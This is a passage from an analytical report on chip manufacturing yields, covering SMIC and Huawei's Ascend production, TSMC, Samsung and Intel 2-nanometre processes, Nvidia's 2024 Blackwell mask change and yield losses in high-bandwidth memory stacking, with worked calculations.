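Accelerators sell for far more than their silicon costs, so they can be worth producing at yields that would be financially unreasonable for a cheap chip. This weakens one reason Tom's Hardware gave for doubting the 20% yield figure for the 910B, which was that production would make no financial sense. Suppose a processed wafer costs $10,000 and holds 85 Ascend 910C dies. The two dies in a package cost about $600 at 40% yield and about $1,200 at 20%. Epoch AI assumed a price of around $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950, and a seller could easily absorb an extra $600 at prices like that.

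Other Chinese companies have made the same choice. Cambricon, another AI chip designer, planned to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026 even though about four in five of its dies missed their targets, according to Tom's Hardware. Buyers have few alternatives. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reported that large Chinese technology companies had moved their orders to domestic accelerators after the US tightened its controls.

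Low yield also has less effect on Huawei's output because memory runs out first. At 20,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield, SMIC could make enough dies for about 2 million 910C packages a year, of which 1.5 million would survive packaging at the 75% rate. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total production in 2026 at the same 1.5 million accelerators, limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to reach 60,000 wafers a month that year, three times the 20,000 needed for that output. Packaging losses are more serious than low die yield because a failed package can waste good memory as well as the logic dies.

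Selling early also helps engineers learn, because every production wafer adds to the records they can search for causes of failure. Intel's early shipments were small, so its engineers had fewer records to study. But a busy fab has longer queues and less room for experiments. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reported that SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity. That figure covers all of SMIC's processes, including older ones, but if the 7-nanometre lines are as busy, Kingman's approximation gives waits about 2.6 times as long as at 85% utilisation.

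Huawei was confident enough to bring its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Epoch AI expects that chip to use N+3 as well, so SMIC's engineers can build on what they learn from the Ascend 950.

The following process, N+4, will be harder to manufacture. Ahmad and Wagner estimated that it could reach the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, but only if SMIC reduced the pitch of another important wiring layer from 40 nanometres to about 35. That layer would then need quadruple patterning, as Intel's layer did at 36 nanometres.

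## The 2-nanometre generation at TSMC, Samsung and Intel

While SMIC works towards densities that TSMC reached years ago, the leading chipmakers have redesigned the transistor so that the gate, which switches it on and off, surrounds the channel that carries the current. The new processes with this design are TSMC's N2, Samsung's SF2 and Intel's closest equivalent, 18A. "2-nanometre" is the name of the generation, not the size of any part.

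### Building a gate around the channel

A transistor's gate uses an electric field to control the current through the channel. As transistors get shorter, more current leaks through the parts of the channel farthest from the gate, even when the transistor is off. A FinFET's gate leaves the base of the fin uncovered. In the new design, the gate surrounds each of several stacked silicon sheets, so it can shut off a shorter channel.

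To make the stack, the fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and cuts them into narrow strips. It adds insulating spacers at the ends of the silicon-germanium layers and connects the silicon layers to the rest of the transistor. An etch then removes the silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon sheets suspended roughly 10 nanometres apart. Finally, the fab lines the gaps between them with a thin insulator and fills them with gate metal.

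The etch has to remove silicon-germanium and leave silicon, a very similar material. Suppose it removes silicon-germanium 50 times as fast as silicon, and the silicon sheets are 40 nanometres wide. The etch works inward from both sides, so it has to travel 20 nanometres to reach the middle. In that time it also removes 0.4 nanometres from the top and 0.4 from the bottom of each sheet near the edges, which leaves a 5-nanometre-thick sheet 16% thinner there than at its centre. If engineers shorten the etch to avoid this, residue may stay in the gaps between the sheets and keep the gate metal out.

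Other new faults include sheets that stick together, spacers that leak and empty pockets in the gate metal. Small differences in thickness usually leave a transistor working but change its switching voltage, which can make a chip too slow or disrupt a memory cell. Ordinary inspection misses most of these faults, but the electrical test after the first metal layer can reveal them weeks before the wafer is finished.

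### TSMC's defect-density chart

In April 2025, TSMC showed customers a chart of defect density for N2 and three earlier generations, N7, N5 and N3. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, the chart covers the period from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. Defect density falls steeply in every generation, fastest at first for N5 and more gradually for N7. N2 was then two quarters from mass production, so the chart can include at most about three months of its data.

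The vertical axis has no numbers, so nobody can calculate a yield from it. If a line falls by half, defect density could have dropped from 0.4 to 0.2 per cm² or from 0.1 to 0.05. An 8 cm² die without spare circuits would yield 20% at 0.2 defects per cm² and 67% at 0.05.

Press accounts also disagree about how N2's defect density compares with that of earlier nodes. Tom's Hardware wrote that N2 had a lower defect density than N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage, but later in the same article that N2 started above N5 and closely followed N3. Both could be true if N2's defect density started high and fell below the others within that one quarter. The article's illustration is an AI-generated redrawing of TSMC's slide, so it can't settle the question.

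The comparison also depends on when TSMC chooses to declare mass production. If it waits until defect density is low enough, all its processes will show similar defect densities at that point, including any that arrived late. The chart is therefore good evidence that the new transistor had not caused a serious setback by April 2025, but weak evidence that N2 was better than N5.

### Learning from volume and variety

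TSMC attributed faster improvement to high production volume and a wide variety of products. It said N2 had more new tape-outs than earlier generations at the same stage. (A tape-out is the moment when a designer hands a finished layout to the fab.)

Higher volume speeds up yield learning because more wafers give engineers more failures to study and larger samples for split-lot experiments. Suppose defect density falls by 20% each time the total number of wafers made doubles, borrowing the average learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found for DRAM. Five fabs running in parallel would then reach a defect density 40% lower than one fab would in the same time, provided each fab applied what the others had learned. If each fab learned only from its own wafers, the extra four would increase output but would not make defect density fall any faster.

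Making a variety of products helps a fab find faults sooner, because a layout shape that is rare in a phone processor may be common in a network chip. But every new layout can bring new faults, and spreading the same number of wafers over more products leaves fewer of each to compare.

Failures are also easier to diagnose on small dies than on large ones. At 0.5 defects per cm², 77% of failed 1 cm² dies have exactly one defect, compared with about 7% of failed 8 cm² dies, which have four on average. When engineers find a defect on a failed small die, it is therefore probably the one that caused the failure. A fab that started a new process with large accelerator dies would discard most of them and learn less from each failure.

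TSMC has a commercial interest in this explanation, because it has the volume and variety that its rivals lack. In 2025 it made 12,682 products for 534 customers across all its processes, according to its annual report. The chart cannot separate the effects of volume and variety from those of better machines or more engineers. Hatch and Mowery found in the 1990s that volume alone did not explain how fast defects fell.

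### N2's first year

TSMC's N2 process went into volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. According to TechNode, TSMC said at a symposium in April 2026 that yield was improving faster than it had for N3 and that five 2-nanometre fabs would begin ramping that year. Most of these fabs are separate sections of two large sites in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.

N2 provided 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and 8% in the third (黃, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, 2026). Total revenue also grew, from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion, so sales of N2 wafers roughly tripled.

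N3 had reached 6% of wafer revenue at the same point, three quarters after its production began. But TSMC was much smaller in 2023, with quarterly revenue of about $17 billion, so N2's revenue in dollars was more than three times N3's. Higher wafer prices account for some of the difference.

Revenue lags well behind production. If a wafer spends 120 days in the fab, the N2 wafers TSMC sold in the third quarter of 2026 entered production between March and early June. TSMC reported that its inventory rose by seven days in the second quarter, to 87 days of sales, mainly because of N2 wafers it had not yet sold.

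In October, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that N2 had entered volume production with good yield and that capacity for the N2 family would more than double in 2027, according to a transcript from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. TSMC has not given a figure for the yield.

Its profit margin offers a rough check on how costly the ramp is. TSMC expected N2 to lower the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. The margin did fall in the third quarter, by 1.3 points to 66.4%, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to higher 2-nanometre shipments. If N2 is a share s of revenue and the rest of the business earns a margin M, then

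reduction in the company's margin = s × (M − m)

where m is N2's own margin. With s at 8% and a reduction of 3 to 4 points, N2 earned a margin of between 20% and 32%, compared with about 70% for everything else. Low yield would produce a gap like this, but so would the cost of new machines in fabs that are not yet full, and TSMC does not separate the two. The estimate does show that N2 was already covering its production costs three quarters after launch.

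### What TSMC has said about A14

TSMC's next full generation, A14, will use a second version of N2's transistor and fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area. When TSMC (2025) announced A14 in April 2025, it said yield was ahead of schedule. By July 2026, TSMC had made a test chip with "close to 90%" yield for a 256-megabit block of SRAM. It plans trial production (known as risk production) in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

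The 90% yield on 256 megabits of SRAM implies a much lower yield for products. N2 fits about 38 megabits of SRAM into a square millimetre, so at a similar density, 256 megabits would take up less than 7 mm². The Poisson formula then gives about 1.6 defects per cm². At that defect density, a 1 cm² phone processor would yield about 21%, and an 8 cm² die would almost never work without spare circuits. The calculation is crude, since SRAM cells are more sensitive to defects than most logic and test chips may have spare rows, but TSMC clearly has a lot of yield learning left to do before 2028.

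In spring 2024, about a year and a half before N2's launch, TSMC reported a yield of over 80% for an N2 memory the same size as the A14 one. A14 seems to have passed that level at least as long before its own launch. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) also described A14 as progressing faster than N2 had at the same stage.

Wei also said in July that developing a technology like A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. If the steepest part of yield learning takes 18 months, it accounts for between a fifth and a third of that time, so even instant yield learning would leave most of the wait for a new process.

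### Samsung's second attempt

Samsung adopted the new transistor first, in a 3-nanometre process in 2022, and began mass production at 2 nanometres in 2025, but the three years of experience did not give it a lead. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* used press reports to put its 2-nanometre yield near 55% in August 2026, which it described as too low for the business to be profitable. Samsung can afford the losses because its memory business is earning record profits.

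The 55% figure comes without a die size. If it refers to a phone processor of about 1 cm², the defect density would be 0.6 per cm². Tesla, Samsung's most important customer, wants a bigger chip. In July 2025, it signed a $16.5 billion contract for processors from Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, where Samsung is also making a version of Tesla's earlier AI5 chip. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said AI5 fits in half the area that a lithography machine can print at once, which would make it up to about 4.3 cm². At 0.6 defects per cm², a die of that size would yield only 8% if it had no spare circuits.

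Tesla has some protection because TSMC is also making AI5. Shilov (2026) reports in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* that Samsung's version taped out months after TSMC's. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, traced the news to a LinkedIn post that a Samsung engineer deleted after the press picked it up.

Reports differ on when Samsung's Texas fab starts production. Tom's Hardware reported that trial production was due by the end of 2026 and full production in 2027, with a target of about 50,000 wafers a month. Farooqui (2026), in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*, reported in mid-September that production had already begun. Both could be right if the September wafers were trial ones. Wafers started in mid-September would spend 120 days in the fab and not be finished until January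 2027, so Samsung probably does not yet have yield results from complete wafers made in Texas.

The Texas engineers also have more to learn than if they were copying an existing process, because they must bring up a new factory and a revised process at the same time. Samsung plans to install SF2P+, a third version of its 2-nanometre process, in its Taylor fab, which received its first equipment in April 2026. Taylor is an ocean away from Samsung's development fabs, which is a disadvantage according to Hatch and Mowery's findings.

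Tesla's larger order, for the later AI6 chip, has reportedly slipped by around six months because an engineering run on Samsung's 2-nanometre line was delayed. Tom's Hardware now expects volume production towards the end of 2027. If that account is right, one late batch of test wafers delayed the chip by the length of about one and a half learning cycles.

Samsung's yield matters to companies other than Tesla because TSMC cannot meet demand. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) linked possible 2-nanometre orders from Broadcom, which designs AI chips for other companies, to output at Samsung's Taylor plant. *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) reported in December that Amazon and Google were also considering Samsung. If a chip yields 20% at Samsung and 60% at TSMC, Taylor's planned 50,000 wafers a month would supply as many good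 dies as about 17,000 TSMC wafers.

### Intel's 18A

Intel made two large changes at once in 18A. It adopted the surrounding gate and moved the power wires from the front of the wafer to the back, which leaves more room for signal wires. To reach the back, the fab bonds the finished front to a second wafer, turns the pair over and grinds away almost all of the original silicon. Bonding can stretch the wafer slightly, so contacts made from the back may miss their targets.

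Power wires on the back also make diagnosis harder. Engineers often find a faulty circuit by shining infrared light through the silicon on the back of a chip. Metal wires there block the light. Intel prepared by first testing the back-side wiring with an older, well-understood transistor, so that engineers could tell whether the wiring or the new transistor had caused a fault. TSMC has spread the changes over two processes. Its annual report describes A16, its first with power wires on the back, as built on N2 and N2's design rules.

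Of the three companies, only Intel has published a defect density. In September 2024, about a year before 18A entered volume production, Intel said the process had fewer than 0.40 defects per cm². At 0.40, 67% of 1 cm² dies would work, but only 4% of 8 cm² dies without spare circuits would, so the process was suitable for laptop chips but not yet for large accelerators.

In October 2025, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said yields were high enough to supply customers but too low for normal profit margins, and that they might not reach a level acceptable to the industry until 2027. In November, another executive, John Pitzer, said yield was improving by about 7% a month. If each month's gain is 7% of the previous month's yield, a yield of 40% would reach 60% in six months, which is much faster than the rise reported for Huawei's chips. Yield cannot keep rising at that rate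 for long, because it cannot exceed 100%.

Intel's first products on 18A use small dies. Its Panther Lake laptop chips came to market in January 2026, and its Clearwater Forest server processor divides its 288 cores among 12 compute dies. Intel can therefore sell 18A server chips at a defect density that would ruin most dies the size of an H100.

### Why large accelerators usually come later

Phone processors have usually been the first high-volume products on a new TSMC process, and Nvidia's large accelerators have followed much later.

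| Process | Volume production began | First iPhone processor | Nvidia accelerator | Months between the two chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | Second quarter of 2018 | A12, September 2018 | A100, May 2020 | 20 |
| N5 | Second quarter of 2020 | A14, October 2020 | H100, October 2022 | 24 |
| N3 | December 2022 | A17 Pro, September 2023 | Rubin, scheduled for the second half of 2026 | 34 or more |

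The H100 and Rubin also use later, improved versions of their processes. So Apple, whose dies are about an eighth the size of Nvidia's, has borne much of the early yield loss, and Nvidia has started with processes that engineers had already spent two years or more improving.

Spare cores make it less likely that poor yield kept the accelerators waiting. When defect density falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per cm², yield rises by a factor of 1.9 for the repairable accelerator die in the earlier examples and 1.5 for a phone chip. The accelerator gains more by waiting, but its price is high enough that it could already make a profit at the starting yield of 45%.

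However, large chips can arrive early on a new process when a company wants them enough. AMD launched data-centre accelerators with a 331 mm² die on N7 in November 2018, two months after the first 7-nanometre iPhone. Apple's M3 Max laptop chip, which has 92 billion transistors compared with the H100's 80 billion, went on sale two months after the first N3 iPhone. Yield was probably one of several reasons for the delay, since Nvidia brought out a new data-centre architecture only about every two years in this period and Apple reserved much of the early capacity.

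### Accelerators on N2

AMD is breaking the pattern again with its MI455X accelerator, whose compute dies use N2. In January 2026, AMD said it would launch the chip in the second half of the year, less than a year after N2 entered volume production. Its previous accelerator, the MI355X, came out two and a half years after N3 production began.

AMD can adopt N2 sooner partly because it builds its accelerators from several smaller dies. The MI455X combines 12 compute and input-output dies, some on N2 and others on the more mature N3. The compute dies of AMD's MI300X, from 2023, measure about 1.15 cm² each, close to the size of a phone chip. At 0.3 defects per cm², a die of that size yields 71% without any spare circuits, compared with 9% for a die of 8 cm², roughly the size of Nvidia's H100.

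Splitting the chip moves some of the risk to packaging. If each of 12 dies attaches successfully 99% of the time, only 89% of packages survive that stage. AMD also has to test the dies thoroughly before assembly, because one bad die can ruin the other eleven.

Most other accelerators of 2026 and 2027 will still use N3. Nvidia chose it for Rubin and for Rubin Ultra, which is planned for 2027, and Amazon introduced its first 3-nanometre accelerator, Trainium3, in December 2025. Amazon and Google are reportedly interested in Samsung, which suggests that more large customers want 2-nanometre capacity, but new designs would take time to reach production.

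TSMC's building plans also suggest that N3 will have a long life. Wei said in October that TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but is making an exception for N3. According to 华尔街见闻's transcript, new N3 fabs are due to start production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, in Tainan again in the first half of 2028, and in Japan in 2028. N3 provided 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, four times N2's share. For the next year or two, the supply of accelerators will therefore depend more on how quickly TSMC can equip the new N3 fabs and raise their yields to match the existing ones than on how quickly it improves N2.

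## Nvidia's Blackwell and its 2024 mask change

Nvidia usually waits for a process to mature, but in 2024 the yield of its new accelerator, Blackwell, was so low that Nvidia had to change the masks before it could ship in volume. TSMC had by then been making chips with the same family of processes for four years. Nvidia has confirmed the low yield and the mask change, but most of the detail about what went wrong comes from analysts and reporters.

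### Two large dies and a new kind of package

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, describing it as two dies joined by a link that carries 10 terabytes a second. Each die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Both are made on TSMC's 4NP process, which belongs to the same 5-nanometre family as the H100's process. TechInsights' *Blackwell Sets New AI Performance Bar* noted that the market had expected a 3-nanometre chip.

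The package was much less familiar than the process. The two dies exchange data with each other and with eight stacks of memory, through wires too fine for an ordinary circuit board. In CoWoS-S, the older version of TSMC's packaging, the dies and memory sit on one thin slab of silicon that contains this wiring. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, explained that silicon is brittle and that the slab becomes impractical beyond about 3.5 times the area of the largest printable die. Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use the newer version, CoWoS-L, which replaces the slab with an organic material and embeds small silicon bridges where the wiring has to be densest.

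Each bridge is one more part that can fail. If TSMC attaches each of the two dies and eight memory stacks successfully 99% of the time, 90% of packages survive assembly. Adding ten bridges that are just as reliable lowers that to 82%. If each bridge works only 95% of the time, as might happen early in a production ramp, 54% of packages survive.

Heat makes the package harder to build because organic materials shrink more than silicon as they cool. Silicon shrinks by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius, and a typical organic material by about 15. Solder sets at a little over 200°C. If the layers could shrink freely from there to room temperature, a point 25 mm from the package's centre would move about 60 micrometres further in the organic material than in the silicon. The finest solder connections are only a few tens of micrometres apart. Because the solder holds the layers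 together, the package bends. Patel and colleagues named this warping as one of Blackwell's problems, along with the need to place the bridges between the two main dies very accurately.

### From announcement to volume shipments

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about four weeks after calendar quarters. In May 2024, according to Quartz, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Blackwell would start shipping in its second fiscal quarter, which ended on 28 July. Shipments were to increase in the third fiscal quarter.

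Customers received only samples of Blackwell in the second quarter. At the start of August, the technology news site The Information reported that a design flaw would delay shipments by three months or more (Oreskovic, 2024, *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall*). The report relied on two unnamed sources, and SemiAnalysis published its own account two days later (CRN, *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues*).

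Nvidia at first disputed the reports of a delay. It then said in its *Form 8-K* (2024) on 28 August that it had changed a Blackwell mask "to improve production yield" and would begin the production ramp in the fourth fiscal quarter, which runs from late October to late January. Huang told analysts the same day that the change was complete and had not altered how the chip functioned.

It is unclear when engineers first noticed the problem. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* reports that TSMC found it late in production. Nvidia wrote down low-yielding material in the quarter ending 28 July, so the faulty chips probably existed by then.

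The commonly cited three-month delay is SemiAnalysis's estimate. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia's Blackwell fix to bust out billions in Q4* reports that SemiAnalysis moved its expected start of production from the middle of the third calendar quarter to the middle of the fourth. Nvidia has not confirmed how long the delay was, but in its own statements it also moved the ramp back by one quarter.

In November, Nvidia (2024) said that Blackwell was in full production and that the company had shipped 13,000 samples in the quarter to October. It reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025, well above the "several billion dollars" it had forecast in August. Blackwell brought in about $24 billion in the following quarter, nearly 70% of the company's revenue from data-centre processors.

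### What Nvidia confirmed and what others reported

In October 2024, Huang said a design flaw had lowered the yield and that it was "100% Nvidia's fault", according to TechCentral's *Nvidia Blackwell design flaw fixed with TSMC help* (2024). HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed* adds that he dismissed reports of tension with TSMC as "fake news". He also said Nvidia had designed seven types of chip from scratch for a Blackwell computer and had to ramp up production of all of them at once. If each type had a 10% chance of needing a late redesign, the chance of at least one needing it would have been 52%.

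Nvidia has not said which layers it changed. Patel and colleagues reported rumours of two redesigns, one of the silicon bridges and the other of the Blackwell die's top few wiring layers and its bumps, the tiny solder connections that join the die to the package. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia addresses significant Blackwell yield issues, production ramps in Q4* (2024) linked the second redesign to warping. Moving the bumps or strengthening the metal beneath them could plausibly help a die withstand warping.

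heise online's *Nvidia cracks 30 billion US dollars, but admits Blackwell problems* gave a different account. At Hot Chips, an industry conference held that week, people were saying that yield was below 10% because Nvidia had packed the transistors too densely. Random defects are very unlikely to explain a figure that low. With 80% of its area repairable, an 8 cm² die would yield less than 10% only if the defect density exceeded 1.4 per cm², many times what a mature process should have. The flaw would have to be systematic or arise in packaging.

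The explanation involving the top layers and the package is more convincing than the one about dense transistors. Spacing out transistors means changing the first layers and starting over with new wafers, which would be hard to do in a delay of about three months. SemiAnalysis also expected Nvidia to introduce a single-die version, which could use the older CoWoS-S. A press report reposted in *Why the Blackwell delay?* said Nvidia had told a cloud provider it might do this to avoid the problem. A single-die version would make sense if the fault lay in joining two dies.

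Huang could truthfully call this a design flaw even if the chips failed in TSMC's packaging plant. Nvidia designs the bumps and upper wiring, but they work only if they suit the way TSMC's package bends. Engineers working on the process alone might have missed the fault, because it depended on how the design and the package interacted.

### Why a change to the last layers saves months

A new mask for an upper layer affects only the steps from that layer onwards. The fab can stop wafers before that layer, store them, and finish them when the new mask arrives. Chip designers sometimes hold back part of an early batch in case the wiring has a mistake.

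Consider a 90-day process with 60 mask levels, each taking 1.5 days, and a correction that affects only the last five. A held wafer needs about another week in the fab, while a new one needs 13 weeks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes that a finished wafer takes about 10 more weeks to become a finished accelerator, including testing and packaging. If new masks take three weeks to make, the two options compare as follows:

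| Stage | Change to the last five levels | Change to all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Making the masks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Processing in the fab | 1 week | 13 weeks |
| Testing, packaging and assembly | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Total | 14 weeks | 26 weeks |

The shorter total is close to SemiAnalysis's three months. Analysts could disagree about how serious a mask change is because replacing the mask is fairly simple, but customers still have to wait for the fab and the packaging plant. Jack Gold told Fierce Sensors that Nvidia's change was "not really that big of a deal", while Patrick Moorhead said it had undoubtedly delayed Nvidia by months.

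Holding wafers also limits the waste. In steady production, about 92% of the wafers in the example fab would not yet have reached the last five levels, so the new masks could save them. Dies that had already passed those levels would keep the old pattern and its low yield. The method does not help with a fault in the transistors. Stored wafers also tie up money and need protection from moisture and oxidation, and engineers may have to wait for finished packages to learn whether the correction worked.

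Nvidia has not said whether it held wafers, but the dates suggest that it did not start again from bare silicon. If the new masks were ready around 28 August, when Huang called the change complete, wafers started then would have become finished accelerators in early February 2025, but Nvidia had already sold $11 billion of Blackwell products by 26 January. A complete restart would fit these dates only if the masks had been ready much earlier in the summer.

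### The cost in inventory and margin

A company makes an inventory provision when it expects to sell goods below cost or not at all. Nvidia's provisions cover all its products, so only part of each figure relates to Blackwell.

| Nvidia's fiscal quarter | Blackwell's status | Inventory provisions | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2024 | Announced | About $0.4 billion | 78.4% |
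| May to July 2024 | First samples, low yield | $908 million | 75.1% |
| August to October 2024 | 13,000 samples shipped | $865 million | 74.6% |

Nvidia said the $908 million was primarily for low-yielding Blackwell material. If an accelerator costs $6,000 to make, that would pay for about 150,000 of them. The number actually lost was probably lower, since the total includes other products.

After subtracting $85 million that Nvidia recovered from earlier provisions, the net cost reduced gross margin by 2.7 percentage points. This was not unusual for Nvidia, since provisions of $576 million a year earlier, before Blackwell, had reduced gross margin by 3.6 points because revenue was less than half as large.

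Low yield accounts for only part of the 3.3-point fall in gross margin between April and July. Nvidia also attributed the fall to a higher share of new products. In May, Nvidia had forecast a margin of 74.8% for the July quarter, slightly below the actual result, so it may have expected some of the write-down by then.

Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2024) does not link the $865 million to Blackwell when it explains the next quarter's margin. In November, the company told analysts that its margin would drop to the low 70s as Blackwell production ramped up and return to the mid-70s afterward. Low yield could contribute to such a drop, but so could the cost of more complex systems, which Nvidia had given as the main reason for the decline up to October.

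### How much low yield delayed deployment

If the whole ramp had happened one quarter earlier, customers would have received about $35 billion worth of Blackwell products by late January 2025, instead of $11 billion. That $24 billion difference is an upper limit on what the yield problem delayed, because TSMC might not have been able to package that many chips sooner.

Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia and TSMC were aiming for more than a million chips a quarter. If 16 packages fit on a packaging wafer, a million chips a quarter would take about 21,000 wafers a month, even if none were lost. Epoch AI puts TSMC's total CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024 at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month, for all customers. Much of that capacity was equipped for CoWoS-S, and TSMC was still converting one plant and building another for CoWoS-L.

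Low yield makes a packaging shortage worse. If only 54% of packages worked, producing a million working chips a quarter would take about 39,000 wafers a month, roughly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. Nobody outside Nvidia and TSMC can therefore cleanly separate the effect of low yield from that of limited packaging capacity. But supply stayed tight after the mask change raised yields. Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q3, sees Hopper, Blackwell shipping in Q4* quotes Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, saying that both Blackwell and the older Hopper generation had supply constraints. Hopper, which includes the H100, did not have Blackwell's design flaw.

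Hopper also filled much of the gap. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 17% in the quarter to October, to $30.8 billion, with hardly any Blackwell sales. In training tests that Nvidia cited that November, a Blackwell accelerator was 2.2 times as fast as a Hopper one. The Blackwell accelerator has two dies, each about the size of Hopper's single die, so each was only about 10% faster. For training, a wafer of Hopper chips was therefore almost as useful as a wafer of Blackwell chips. Blackwell's advantage was larger for running very big models, where its memory and faster links matter more.

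Customers also needed working servers before they could use the chips. Nvidia's main Blackwell product, the GB200 NVL72, puts 72 accelerators in one liquid-cooled rack. Patel and colleagues put its power use at about 125 kilowatts, compared with 12 to 20 for a rack in most data centres. In August 2024 they listed overheating, leaking hose connections, and problems with power delivery and circuit boards, but they considered most of these minor and did not attribute the delay to them.

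Rack assembly also has something like a yield. If each accelerator and its connections work 99% of the time at first assembly, all 72 will work in only 48% of racks. Technicians can replace faulty parts, so the faults delay racks more than they waste hardware. In November 2024, The Information reported that Blackwell chips were overheating in some racks. Nvidia replied that it was "normal and expected" for some customers to change their racks' configuration, according to Fortune (2024).

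Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* reported that delivery of the first NVL72 racks had slipped from early November to January, then recovered to the first week of December. At the March announcement, TechInsights had already expected most Blackwell deliveries to come in 2025. This fits the view of Patel and colleagues that the trouble reduced volumes more than it delayed the first shipments. Low yield probably delayed deliveries to customers by one to three months at the start of the ramp. From early 2025, packaging capacity and rack assembly were more likely than yield to limit deliveries.

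### Rubin's ramp in 2026

Nvidia's next accelerator, Rubin, also joins two very large dies with CoWoS-L, so TSMC and Nvidia can use what they learned from Blackwell about bending and bridges. Rubin moves to N3, a process TSMC already has experience with but Nvidia has not used before in its data-centre accelerators, and uses a new generation of high-bandwidth memory.

In January 2026, Huang said that Rubin was in full production and that systems would follow in the second half of the year. "Full production" can precede volume shipments by many months. If a wafer spends 110 days in the fab and its chips spend another 10 weeks in testing and packaging, a wafer started in early January yields finished accelerators in early July.

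Nvidia's accounts have not shown a clear sign that Rubin has had trouble like Blackwell's. For the quarter from August to October 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion and a gross margin of 74.0%, compared with the low 70s it had expected during Blackwell's ramp. But the company is now so large that its margin is a poor guide to yield. A provision of $908 million was 3% of its revenue in mid-2024 and would be 0.8% of the forecast revenue. Nvidia could take a write-down on Rubin as large as Blackwell's without much visible effect on its profits.

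## High-bandwidth memory at SK Hynix, Samsung and CXMT

Each Rubin accelerator also needs eight working stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside its two logic dies. Almost all HBM comes from three companies. SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures quoted by Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to become the fourth supplier.

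### How a memory stack is made

HBM consists of stacked DRAM dies. An HBM3E stack, the type used in later versions of Blackwell, holds 8 or 12 memory dies and exchanges data with the processor through 1,024 wires at up to 1.2 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Rubin's HBM4 has twice as many wires.

The fab makes the DRAM wafers in nearly the usual way, but it also etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. A tester then checks every die, and spare rows and columns of memory cells replace faulty ones where possible. The maker glues the wafer face down to a stiff carrier and grinds away the back until the copper shows. It then adds tiny solder bumps, cuts the wafer into dies, and stacks the good ones on a base die, which passes data between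 the memory and the processor.

The dies must be very thin. A finished HBM3E stack is 720 micrometres high, slightly less than the thickness of an ordinary wafer. A stack of 12 memory dies and a base die therefore has an average of 55 micrometres for each die and the gap next to it. Silicon this thin bends easily, and grinding can leave small cracks that spread later.

The maker tests the finished stack at high temperature and full speed, then sends it to a packaging plant to be packaged with the logic dies. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that HBM took 1.5 to 2 months longer to make than ordinary DRAM, and that more than two quarters passed between starting a wafer and finishing the packaged product. Engineers who change the DRAM can therefore complete fewer than two consecutive learning cycles a year. Those who change only the stacking can go faster, because they can start each cycle from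 finished DRAM wafers kept in storage.

### How losses multiply

Success rates multiply across the layers of a stack, as they do across the parts of a package. With n layers that each succeed with probability p, the yield is

Y = pⁿ

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

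These figures assume that the maker stacks only good dies. If it stacked untested dies from wafers with 80% yield, only 7% of 12-layer stacks would work.

Testing before stacking can't find every bad die. The bumps that will carry the data are too small and fragile for test needles, so the tester uses a few larger pads and cannot check everything at full speed. If 1% of the dies that pass have a hidden fault, the yield of a 12-layer stack is at most 89%, and if 1% of the bonds also fail, it falls to 79%. Spare vertical wires recover some of this loss because the stack can route a signal around a broken connection.

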